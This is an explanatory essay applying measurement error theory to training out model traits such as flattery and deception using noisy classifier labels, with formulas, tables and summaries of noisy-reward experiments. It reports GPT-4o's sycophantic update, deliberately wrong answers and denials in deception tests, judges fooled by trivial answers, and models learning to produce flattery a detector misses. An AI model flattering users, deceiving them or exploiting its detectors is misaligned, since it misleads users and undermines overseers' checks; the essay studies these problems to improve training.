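# What measurement error theory says about training out unwanted model traits with noisy labels

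## The trait, the label and the ways a label enters training

Measurement error theory is the branch of statistics that deals with differences between the recorded and true values of a variable. Epidemiologists and econometricians developed it because they can rarely observe directly what they study. For example, they use questionnaires to estimate what patients eat and street monitors to estimate the pollution pedestrians breathe. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold point out in *Reflection on modern methods* (2020) that about half of the research articles in leading epidemiology journals mention measurement error as a possible limitation, but few use the statistical methods that could reduce its effects.

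Developers who try to train an unwanted trait such as flattery or deception out of a language model cannot check millions of outputs for the trait directly. They train against a detector's labels instead, and some of those labels are wrong. Measurement error theory has results on how much of the trait remains after such training, when the training backfires and what a developer can correct.

### A flattering chatbot

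In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training behind the update. The company starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of ideal responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, reward signals score them, and each training step makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often take part of the score from a reward model, a second model fitted to human judgements to predict how much people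 would approve of a response.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy.

Suppose a developer in this position builds a classifier that reads each response and flags flattery. The classifier is good but imperfect. Four quantities then describe each response:

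- The trait, T, equals 1 if the response flatters the user and 0 if it does not, whether or not anybody notices.
- The label, W, is the classifier's verdict: 1 for flagged, 0 for unflagged.
- D is the wanted quality, here how helpful the response is.
- Y is the approval that the response earns, such as a thumbs-up, a rater's score or the output of a reward model.

Helpfulness raises approval, so a causal arrow runs from D to Y. Flattery also raises approval, at least with some users, so another arrow runs from T to Y. This is why training on approval can increase flattery. A third arrow runs from T to W, because flattery is usually what triggers the classifier. But W has other causes, such as the response's length, punctuation or topic, and these produce the classifier's errors.

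T and D also share causes. A warm, encouraging style can make a response both more useful to a nervous beginner and more flattering. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, conceded that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. Because T and D tend to occur together and both raise Y, T confounds the effect of D on Y, in the epidemiological sense. An analyst who estimates how much helpfulness raises approval will attribute to helpfulness some of the approval that flattery produced.

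No arrow runs from W to Y, because users never see the classifier's label and so it cannot affect their approval. Hernán and Cole (2009), in *Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias*, make the general point about observational studies, where a record of statin use in a medical file has no effect on the patient's liver. In a randomised trial, however, the recorded assignment to a drug does affect the patient, because it determines who takes the drug. Training resembles the trial, because once a developer rewards, deletes or tags responses according to W, the label and its errors shape the model.

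### Error rates and the running example

Sensitivity is the share of responses with the trait that the detector flags, P(W=1 | T=1). Specificity is the share of clean responses that it leaves unflagged, P(W=0 | T=0). A missed detection is a flattering response labelled clean, and a false alarm is a clean response labelled flattering. Youden's J combines the two rates:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

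J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags responses at random, whatever share it flags. The running example is a detector with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95, which gives J = 0.75. It misses one flattering response in five and wrongly flags one clean response in twenty.

High sensitivity alone means little. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a tutorial for clinicians, describes a real test with 98% sensitivity and 16% specificity, which gives a J of only 0.14. Most detectors produce a score and flag whatever passes a cut-off, and *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* explains how moving the cut-off changes the proportions of all four possible outcomes. The developer's choice of cut-off therefore partly determines the error rates.

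J also doesn't show how errors divide between false positives and false negatives. *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a simulation study of diagnostic tests, lists several pairs of sensitivity and specificity that share J = 0.4, among them 0.70 with 0.70 and 0.57 with 0.83. The detector in the running example has the same J as one with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.80, but the second detector would raise four times as many false alarms.

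Sensitivity and specificity start from the truth and ask about the label. A developer looking at a pile of flagged responses needs the reverse, which the predictive values supply. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged responses that really have the trait; the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged responses that are really clean. Both depend on how common the trait is. Writing π for its prevalence, the positive predictive value is

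P(T=1 | W=1) = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

For 10,000 responses, the running detector gives these results:

| Prevalence of flattery | Correctly flagged | Missed detections | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,400 | 600 | 350 | 87.3% | 91.7% |
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64.0% | 97.7% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 13.9% | 99.8% |

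The detector is the same in every row. If training reduces flattery from 30% of responses to 1%, the share of the detector's flags that are correct falls from seven in eight to one in seven.

Clinicians can usually treat sensitivity and specificity as stable, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises, but this works poorly for language models. The evidence comes mostly from research on verifiers, the programs or models that decide whether an answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct and therefore earns a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 such studies, reports one verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

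In verifier research, a "positive" is a correct answer, so Gupta and Joshi call a rewarded wrong answer a "false positive". *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which studies tests that let faulty programs pass, uses the term the same way. If wrongness is the trait, the terms are reversed, so a rewarded wrong answer is a missed detection and a correct answer that the verifier rejects is a false alarm.

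J is the same whether a classifier is treated as a detector of bad responses or a verifier of good ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with faulty verifiers, defines J as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Treated as a verifier, the detector in the running example accepts 95% of good responses and 20% of bad ones, so J is again 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. The names of the errors do change, because a verifier's false positive is a detector's missed detection. *Rate or Fate?* reports that a high rate of false positives often does more damage than a high rate of false negatives at the same J. For a flattery classifier, the equivalent is that missed detections often do more damage than false alarms.

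### Kinds of error

Much of the theory starts from classical error, in which the measurement equals the truth plus noise:

W = T + E

The noise E averages zero and is unrelated to T. Classical error suits quantities measured on a scale. If human raters score how flattering a response is from 1 to 7, and each rater is sometimes a point too high and sometimes a point too low, their scores have roughly this form. The reliability λ is the share of the scores' variance that comes from true differences in flattery, Var(T) / Var(W). If the true differences have a variance of 2 and the noise has a variance of 1, the reliability is two thirds.

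A yes-or-no label cannot have classical error. When T is 1 the label can only be right or too low, and when T is 0 it can only be right or too high. For the running detector the average error is −0.20 on flattering responses and +0.05 on clean ones, so it depends on the truth. Statisticians call error in a categorical variable misclassification and describe it with sensitivity and specificity in place of a noise variance. On average the label then follows

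E[W | T] = 0.05 + 0.75 T

and the slope is J.

What the errors depend on often matters more than how many there are. Error is nondifferential if, once T is known, the label carries no further information about other variables, such as the response's quality or reward. For example, a classifier that misses 20% of flattering responses, whether or not users liked them, has nondifferential error with respect to approval. If it instead catches 90% of the flattery users disliked, because that flattery is effusive, and 70% of the flattery they liked, because that is subtle, its error is differential, and it misses more of the flattery that approval rewards most. When the two groups are equally large, overall sensitivity is 0.80 in both cases, so a developer who checks only that figure cannot tell them apart.

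Keeping the approval data away from the classifier does not rule this out, and van Smeden and colleagues list the belief that it does among their five myths about measurement error. Their counterexample is a study that asks people about their family history of a disease before any of them falls ill. People with a strong family history recall it better and also fall ill more often, so the accuracy of their answers is related to an outcome that has not happened yet. Subtle flattery can create the same kind of link, because its subtlety both fools the classifier and pleases the user. Uneven error has been measured in verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite one that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

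Whether error counts as nondifferential also depends on what the analyst holds fixed. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* defines the term within groups that share the same background characteristics. A flattery classifier might be equally sensitive to liked and disliked flattery within each topic, but less sensitive to both in conversations about poetry than in medical ones. If users also like flattery more in the poetry conversations, the error is nondifferential within each topic but differential when the topics are pooled.

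Dependent error occurs when the errors in two measurements are correlated. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives the standard example of a questionnaire on which people report both their exposure to a hazard and their health. The same problem can arise in training when a developer asks one language model to judge both whether a response flatters and how helpful it is. A confident tone may mislead the model on both questions. Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because their errors overlap. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judge models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

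Dependence and differentiality are separate properties, and Hernán and Cole combine them into four types of error, from independent and nondifferential to dependent and differential. In training, it also matters whether a detector error is exploitable, meaning that it is systematic and the model can learn to produce it more often. Some language-model judges, for instance, approve an answer that consists only of a colon. A model in reinforcement learning has thousands of chances to find out what the detector lets through, whereas a patient's memory errors don't change in response to an epidemiologist's analysis.

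### Four uses of a label

A developer who has labels can use them in four ways:

- Penalise the label in the reward. During reinforcement learning the developer subtracts a fixed amount β whenever the classifier flags a response, so the model learns to maximise Y − βW instead of Y.
- Filter flagged examples out. Before fine-tuning, the developer deletes every example with W = 1 and trains on the rest.
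- Mark flagged examples during training. The developer keeps every example but attaches a short tag to the flagged ones, so that the model learns to associate flattery with the tag. Users then get the model without the tag.
- Adjust for the label when fitting a reward model. The developer gives the reward model W as an extra input, so that W absorbs the approval that flattery earned, and afterwards scores new responses with W held at zero.

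These differ in where W appears in a regression, an equation that relates an outcome on the left to explanatory variables (covariates) on the right.

A penalty puts W on the left, as one term of the reward, which is the outcome. Reinforcement learning in effect estimates how the reward changes as the policy (the model, seen as a probability distribution over outputs) shifts towards one kind of response or another. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, has an example with the same structure. An investigator looks up at the sky to see whether pedestrians will look up too, but a careless assistant fails to record half of those who do, so the recorded effect is weaker than the real one. This weakening is called attenuation, and it means the penalty discourages flattery less than the developer intended.

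Adjusting a reward model puts W on the right. In its simplest form the fit is

Y = a + bD + cW + noise

where b is the credit that the reward model gives to helpfulness. The developer would like to have T in this equation and has only W. *Causal Inference* tells the medical version. Patients who have had hepatitis are less likely to receive a certain drug and more likely to develop liver disease, so a study of the drug must adjust for past hepatitis. The investigators know about it only from a questionnaire, and some patients forget or prefer not to tell. Adjusting for their answers generally fails to remove all the confounding, and the part left over is residual confounding. In the reward model, b keeps some of the credit that belongs to flattery, and reinforcement learning will then act on it.

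Different theorems apply to errors in outcomes and errors in explanatory variables. Nondifferential error in a continuous outcome may leave the estimated effect unbiased but less precise, while the same kind of error in a confounder can bias the estimate in either direction, as van Smeden and colleagues explain. STRATOS, an international group that writes guidance for biostatisticians, treats the two kinds of error separately for this reason. The result that random noise "only slows learning" applies to a label used as a penalty, not to a reward model that adjusts for the same label.

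Marking responses with a tag also puts the label on the right-hand side of a regression, as a predictor, although the regression is implicit. The model learns to predict the text of a response from the prompt and the tag, so the text is the outcome. When flattering responses are missed and left untagged, the model learns that untagged responses sometimes contain flattery.

Filtering uses the label W to decide which examples enter the training data, and W does not appear in the equation. Statisticians call this selection. The negative predictive value is the share of the kept examples that lack the trait. If 10% of examples contain flattery, the detector from the running example passes 8,750 of 10,000, and 200 of those contain flattery.

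### When the truth is itself in doubt

Sensitivity and specificity are defined only if each response either has the trait or lacks it, and a developer can measure them only by finding out which responses have it. Medical researchers use a reference standard, a slower and more trustworthy test, to determine which patients in a sample have a disease. Methods that correct for measurement error usually need such a validation sample. van Smeden and colleagues explicitly state the assumption that there is an agreed underlying reality that the measurement represents imperfectly. They add that this assumption may be less reasonable for complex diseases.

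Flattery can be labelled reasonably well from the text alone, though people will argue about borderline compliments. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) contrast sycophancy, which they note developers can readily measure from behaviour, with strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to accomplish some outcome. Labelling a response deceptive requires a claim about what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, because the same false sentence may be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another.

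Smith and colleagues' examples show how easily a reference standard can be wrong. One test question on virology warns the model that a correct answer will help the user build a bioweapon, and asks for a single letter. If a model that knows the answer gives the wrong letter, it seems to be lying. But Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so on purpose, which suggests it wasn't trying to deceive them. In another test, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach in a reply full of stage directions about its posture and gaze. The benchmark's rule counts this reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model probably treated the scene as fiction. They also used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was a different model called Qwen. Gemini maintained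 this so firmly under questioning that they think the prompt had changed its belief about itself, which would make its claim to be Qwen sincere.

Experiments can distinguish intentional deception from learned habit better than reading transcripts can. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may mean to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. To find out, one has to see what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, researchers can vary a model's scenario and check whether its false statements depend on what it takes its audience to believe. Each behaviour requires a small research project, so it is hard to build a large validation sample this way.

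An easier standard to apply is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. When the model openly states an intent to deceive there, the label is rarely in dispute. Smith and colleagues consider the method sound for current models but warn that it labels deception as benign whenever the model doesn't write down its intent.

The effect on measured error rates can be large. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses are deceptive, and that the deception is explicit in the written reasoning for 60 of them. The detector from the running example makes 80 correct flags and raises 45 false alarms. If it relies on the same verbal cues, it might flag all 60 explicit deceptions but only 20 of the other 40. Checked against the chain of thought, its sensitivity appears to be 100%, because the 20 deceptions it misses are also labeled honest in the reference. Its apparent specificity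 is 875 out of 940, or 93%. The developer therefore computes a J of 0.93 when the real J is 0.75, and any correction based on the measured error rates will be too small.

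## How random label errors weaken the training signal

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much random measurement error weakens an estimated relationship. In model training, how much label errors weaken the signal depends on whether the label is used as an explanatory variable or as part of the reward. The amount of weakening is similar for both uses when the trait is common, but very different when it is rare.

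### Error on a scale

Suppose human raters score flattery from 1 to 7, and a developer wants to know how much approval each point of flattery earns. If the true relation is Y = a + bT + noise, the slope of the best-fitting line is

b = Cov(T, Y) / Var(T)

The developer has only the scores, W = T + E. The noise E is unrelated to T and to Y, so it adds nothing to the covariance, and Cov(W, Y) equals Cov(T, Y). It does add to the variance in the denominator. The slope that the developer finds is therefore

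Cov(T, Y) / [Var(T) + Var(E)] = λb

where λ is the reliability. With a reliability of two thirds, a true slope of 0.30 comes out as 0.20. Collecting more scores of the same quality doesn't help, because λ does not depend on the sample size. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of 0.20. Averaging several raters' scores for each response does help, provided their errors are independent, because it reduces Var(E).

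Spearman worked with correlations, which shrink less. Error in one of the two variables multiplies a correlation by √λ, here 0.82.

### Error in a yes-or-no label

Suppose a developer compares two versions of a chatbot. The old one flatters in 30% of its responses and the new one in 10%. The running detector, with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95, flags 27.5% of the old version's responses and 12.5% of the new version's. The true improvement is 20 percentage points and the measured improvement is 15. Here the label is the outcome, and the share of flagged responses is always

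(1 − specificity) + J × (share with the trait)

The first term is the same for both versions and cancels, so the measured difference is J times the true difference. This holds at any prevalence, as long as the detector has the same error rates on both versions.

The result changes when the label is the explanatory variable. Suppose the developer compares the average approval of flagged and unflagged responses to find out how much flattery pays. The flagged pile contains some clean responses and the unflagged pile contains some flattering ones, so the piles differ less than truly flattering and truly clean responses do. If flattery adds Δ to approval, the measured difference is

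(positive predictive value + negative predictive value − 1) × Δ

Like the predictive values, this factor varies with prevalence. For the running detector, with a true effect of 0.30:

| Prevalence of flattery | Factor when the label is the outcome | Factor when the label is the explanatory variable | Measured effect of flattery on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
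| 1% | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The factor in the third column also equals J × Var(T) / Var(W), so it is the counterpart of λ for yes-or-no labels. As flattery becomes rare, Var(T) approaches zero, but false alarms keep Var(W) well above zero.

Successful training against flattery can mislead a developer. As flattery falls from 30% of responses to 1%, its measured effect on approval falls from 0.24 to 0.04, even though users like flattery as much as before. A developer who concluded that flattery no longer raises approval, and dropped the penalty, would remove the only thing keeping flattery rare.

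Medical simulations show the same pattern. Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, simulated studies of an exposure that affects 10% of people and doubles their risk of disease. In one of their 25 scenarios, the error rates match those of the detector in our running example, and the average estimated risk ratio was 1.59 instead of 2. Most of the drop came from false alarms. The estimate was 1.94 with the same sensitivity but perfect specificity, and 1.69 with perfect sensitivity but a specificity of 0.95.

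### On average, not every time

Attenuation describes an average over many repetitions. In *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) object to the common inference in epidemiology that a study with nondifferential error must have underestimated the effect. They simulated 10,000 studies in each of 144 settings. In one setting, the true risk ratio was 1.5, half the people were exposed, the unexposed had a 1% risk, and sensitivity and specificity were both 0.80. The average estimate was 1.28, but 19% of the studies produced estimates above 1.5, and 9% produced estimates below 1, which would make a harmful exposure look protective.

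Part of this spread comes from chance in which people are sampled. Another part comes from chance in the errors, because a detector with equal error rates in two groups will rarely make exactly equal shares of errors in a finite sample. Whitcomb and Naimi isolated the second part by comparing each noisy estimate with the estimate from the same people's true exposures. In the scenario that matches the detector in the running example, the noisy estimate was larger in 4% of studies.

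Jurek and colleagues list four conditions that even the average result requires: the error rates must be exactly equal across outcomes, the errors must be independent of errors in other variables, the exposure must have only two levels, and the misclassification must not interact with confounding or selection. They warn that small departures from equal error rates can produce a substantial bias away from zero.

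A single training step resembles a very small study. When the example detector labels one flattering and one clean response to the same prompt, with independent errors, it ranks them correctly with probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. It gives both the same label with probability 0.23 and ranks them in reverse with probability 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. The chance of a correct ranking minus the chance of a reversed one is 0.75, which is J. About one such pair in a hundred pushes the model towards flattery, but training still works because the correctly ranked pairs outweigh it.

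### A penalty competes with approval

When the developer trains on Y − βW, a flattering response loses 0.80β on average and a clean one loses 0.05β. Reinforcement learning compares responses with each other, so only the difference of 0.75β, or Jβ, affects training. The detector's errors therefore reduce the penalty for flattery from β to Jβ.

This reduction can cause training to increase a trait it was meant to reduce. Suppose flattery earns 0.30 of extra approval and the developer sets β at 0.35. With a perfect detector, a flattering response would receive 0.05 less net reward than a clean one, and flattery would decline. With the detector from the running example, the effective penalty is only 0.26, so a flattering response receives about 0.04 more than a clean one and training increases flattery. To prevent this, the developer needs β above 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. Dividing the intended penalty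 by J restores its average strength but also amplifies the noise.

### Speed and destination

Much of the theory of noisy rewards leaves out this competition and treats the label as the whole reward. *Rate or Fate?* does so for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method. In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, often eight. The training program scores each response, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage. Each update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

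In its simplest version the analysis sorts all responses to a prompt into good and bad. The model produces a bad one with probability p, and the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if it does not. For the flattery classifier, bad means flattering and accepted means unflagged. The derivation has four steps:

1. A single number z represents the model's tendency towards bad responses, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
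2. The average update changes z in proportion to p(1 − p) times the gap between the average advantages of bad and good responses. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model produces both kinds equally often, because training needs examples of both to compare.
3. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the same factor enters again.
4. The verifier accepts good responses more often than bad ones by J. Dividing by σ(p), the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, gives an advantage gap of J/σ(p).

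Together these give the rate at which the share of bad responses changes:

dp/dt = −η J p²(1 − p)² / σ(p)

Here η is the learning rate, q = specificity − Jp is the share of responses the verifier accepts, and σ(p)² = q(1 − q).

Every factor except J is positive while p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards zero however noisy the labels are. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect. If J is negative, because the verifier accepts bad responses more often than good ones, p rises towards 1. The title contrasts rate with fate because random error slows learning but does not change where it ends, as long as J stays positive.

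*Rate or Fate?* offers the rule of thumb that training at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. Its equation implies a slowdown that grows as the trait disappears. With a perfect detector, σ(p) is √(p(1 − p)), so noisy training runs at

J√(p(1 − p)) / σ(p)

times the speed of clean training. For the running detector this is 0.68 when 10% of responses are flattering and 0.32 when 1% are. The expression is the correlation between the trait and the label, and it lies between the two factors in the earlier table. Solving the equation for successive reductions in flattery gives these training times, in units of 1/η:

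| Reduction in flattery | Perfect detector | Running detector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 10% | 3.6 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 10% to 1% | 14 | 32 | 2.2 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 43 | 268 | 6.2 |

False alarms cause the growing delay. With a perfect detector, eight clean responses in a group all earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the model doesn't update. The detector in the running example flags at least one of them 34% of the time. If it flags exactly one, that response gets an advantage of −2.6 and the others get +0.4 each, so the model takes a large step away from a good response. These steps cancel out over time, but when flattery is rare, false alarms produce most of the contrast between responses. A detector with the same sensitivity and no false alarms would keep 89% of the training speed with error-free labels, however rare flattery became.

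Dividing by the standard deviation is partly responsible. Gupta and Joshi note that J is the exact scaling factor when the training program only subtracts the group average, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO. In that variant, the detector in the running example reduces training speed by a quarter at every prevalence.

### Experiments with noisy rewards

Researchers have tested these predictions mostly on mathematics and programming, where they can check answers reliably and then add errors to the labels on purpose. The unwanted trait in these tests is giving wrong answers, so a missed detection means rewarding a wrong answer and a false alarm means rejecting a correct one.

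*Rate or Fate?* reports a test on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers trained it for 1,410 steps on about 10,000 problems, flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at chosen rates, and repeated each setting five times. The untrained model solved about 13% of held-out problems at the first attempt. The results after training were:

| J | Missed detections | False alarms | Problems solved |
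|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicts the direction in every row. The collapse in the last row is striking for a J so close to zero. *Rate or Fate?* suggests that the length limit may have contributed, because a deteriorating model may write longer responses and the software gives no reward to responses over the limit, which would lower J further. The experiment is weaker evidence about final accuracy, because the noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped, which would happen whether they were heading for the same accuracy or a lower one.

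Two other studies found that models tolerate a lot of noise. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed all the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed the rewards of whole groups of responses while training Qwen3 8B to program. Late in training, the average test score was within one percentage point of the clean run's 0.890 at error rates up to 20%, 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the change at 20% noise runs from a loss of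 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Lv and colleagues' result probably overstates how much noise models can tolerate in general. When they ignored the answers and rewarded stock phrases such as "First, I need to", the same model still peaked at 70.2%. Evidently, much of the gain on this benchmark requires little information about which answers are right. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains did not carry over to other model families, and one of the competing explanations is that the model had already seen the test problems. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that is weaker at mathematics, collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, even though J was still 0.4.

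#### Errors shared across a group

Both studies used errors that affected every response to a question at once, and such errors do less harm under GRPO than the average error rate suggests. Reversing all the rewards in a group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens to a fraction f of groups, the average update is J = 1 − 2f times the clean update. The standard deviation within each group doesn't change, so there is no extra delay when bad responses become rare.

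Independent errors instead scramble the ranking within the group. Plesner and colleagues compared the two kinds of error at a rate of 10%. Qwen3 8B scored 0.883 when they flipped whole groups and 0.863 when they flipped single responses, against 0.884 for clean training. For GLM4 9B, a model from a different developer, the figures were 0.895, 0.835 and 0.884. Each single-response figure comes from only one or two runs, but both models scored lower with single-response flips than with whole-group flips. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite. They chose to flip whole questions because they thought flipping single responses would only make rewards sparser and slow convergence. They trained with PPO, an older method that estimates advantages with a separate model instead of from the group, so their expectation may fit their own set-up better than it fits GRPO.

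#### Fixed budgets and the pull of the starting model

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly challenge the idea that noise only affects the speed of learning. They trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with every combination of missed-detection and false-alarm rates from 0% to 50% in steps of ten points. They also varied the amount of computation by having the models write 8, 16 or 32 responses to each problem. More responses raised accuracy at every noise level but did not close the gaps between noise levels. They conclude that more computation cannot replace a good verifier.

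The equation they fitted to the larger model's results supports J more than their conclusion suggests. It depends on the two error rates almost entirely through their sum. A 50% rate of missed detections alone, a 50% rate of false alarms alone, and 25% of each all give J = 0.5, and the equation predicts accuracies within about 2 points of each other for all three. At J = 0 it predicts a loss of 42 points. It also predicts slightly higher accuracy with a J = 0.5 verifier than with a perfect one, which is hard to trust with a single run per setting.

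In a separate set of runs with equal error rates, Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that extra computation often made up for noise. The larger model did better with 64 responses per problem and 30% errors than with 4 responses and no errors, but it needed 16 times as many responses.

Each run made a single pass through the data, but the short budget can't be the whole explanation for the gaps, because the reward had levelled off well before the end. A likelier cause is the penalty that Mitsuhashi and colleagues, like many developers, applied to keep the model close to its starting point. It grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Rate or Fate?* shows that such a penalty changes the destination. The share of bad responses stops falling at the point p* where the two forces balance:

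κ [log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) − log(p*/(1 − p*))] = η C J p*(1 − p*) / σ(p*)

The left side is the pull back towards the starting share p₀, with strength κ. The right side is the push from the reward, where C is a positive number that depends on how varied the model's good and bad responses are. A smaller J weakens the push, so p* is higher. Suppose flattery starts at 30% and training with error-free labels would level off at 1%. With the same κ and C, training with the running detector's labels would level off at about 2.6%, however long it continued.

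This helps explain other large losses under random noise. Gupta and Joshi report a study that used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. Independent label flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study also left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points. The experiments in *Rate or Fate?* and those by Lv and colleagues did not use a KL penalty.

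#### Errors that repeat the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that random flips are the wrong model of noise. A typical verifier compares each answer with a stored answer key, so if the key is wrong, it gives the same wrong verdict every time. Zhu and Kang took a set of mathematics problems whose keys were supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, removed 16.4% of the problems because some of the keys turned out to be right, and trained the same model on the rest. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

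The theory of random error accounts for this if J is calculated separately for each question. On a question with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every correct answer, so its specificity is zero. It also accepts any wrong answer that matches the key. If 40% of the model's wrong answers match, the verifier rejects the other 60%, so sensitivity is 0.60 and J = 0.60 + 0 − 1 = −0.40. Training then pushes the model towards the key's wrong answer on that question, even if J averaged over all questions is close to 1. If labels are instead flipped at random each time a question comes up, every question has the same positive J.

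The training records fit this account. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones, because the wrong keys were answers it already tended to give. In measurement error theory, these errors are differential because they depend on the question and on what the model tends to write.

Human mistakes also lowered scores. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five larger models scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. This result is the most relevant for a developer whose flattery labels come from people or another language model, because those labels tend to be repeatedly wrong about the same kinds of response.

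The paper by Zhu and Kang and the one by Plesner and colleagues report similar results at low error rates, although their titles contradict each other. The loss was 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys, and about 2 points for Qwen3 8B with 10% of single responses flipped.

#### Which errors cost more

In the Python experiment, missed detections did more harm than false alarms at the same J. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude the reverse from their arithmetic problems. The factor σ(p) may explain the difference. If two verifiers have the same J but exchanged error rates, the equation implies that missed detections do more harm than false alarms when more than half of the responses are bad, and less when fewer than half are. The Python model started with 87% of its answers wrong, while the larger arithmetic model reached an accuracy above 60% with clean rewards. The smaller arithmetic model was wrong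 more often. Contrary to the general conclusion of Mitsuhashi and colleagues, their fitted equation implies that this model loses 14 points from a 50% rate of missed detections alone and 10 from a 50% rate of false alarms alone.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the error rates for correct and incorrect responses separately, but their design could not show whether the two kinds of error have different effects. For each group of responses, they made one random decision about whether to flip the rewards of all the correct responses and another for all the incorrect ones. If they flipped only one set, every response got the same reward, so the group provided no training signal regardless of which set they flipped.

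Unwanted traits are usually rare, so for a developer who uses GRPO, random false alarms should slow training more than random misses do. The detector with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.80 has the same J as the one in the running example, but training against it would run at 50% of the clean speed instead of 68% at 10% prevalence, and at 18% instead of 32% at 1% prevalence. This favours a strict cut-off that flags only clear cases, as long as the flattery it misses is a random sample. If the model can learn to write the kind of flattery that the detector misses, such a cut-off is far more dangerous than this calculation implies.

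### Choosing the response with the best noisy score

A developer can also use a noisy score without any training, by generating several responses and showing the user the one that scores best. This is called best-of-n selection. Suppose the raters' scores again have a reliability of two thirds, with a true variance of 2 and a noise variance of 1, and the developer picks the least flattering of eight responses. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the best guess at a response's true flattery is

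E[T | W] = μ + λ(W − μ)

where μ is the average. The lowest of eight scores will be about 2.5 points below average. The response that earned it will be only 1.6 points below average in truth, because responses with lucky errors are more likely to win. The actual gain is λ times the apparent gain. Perfect scores would have achieved a gain of 2.0, so the noise costs the developer less than the gap between appearance and reality suggests.

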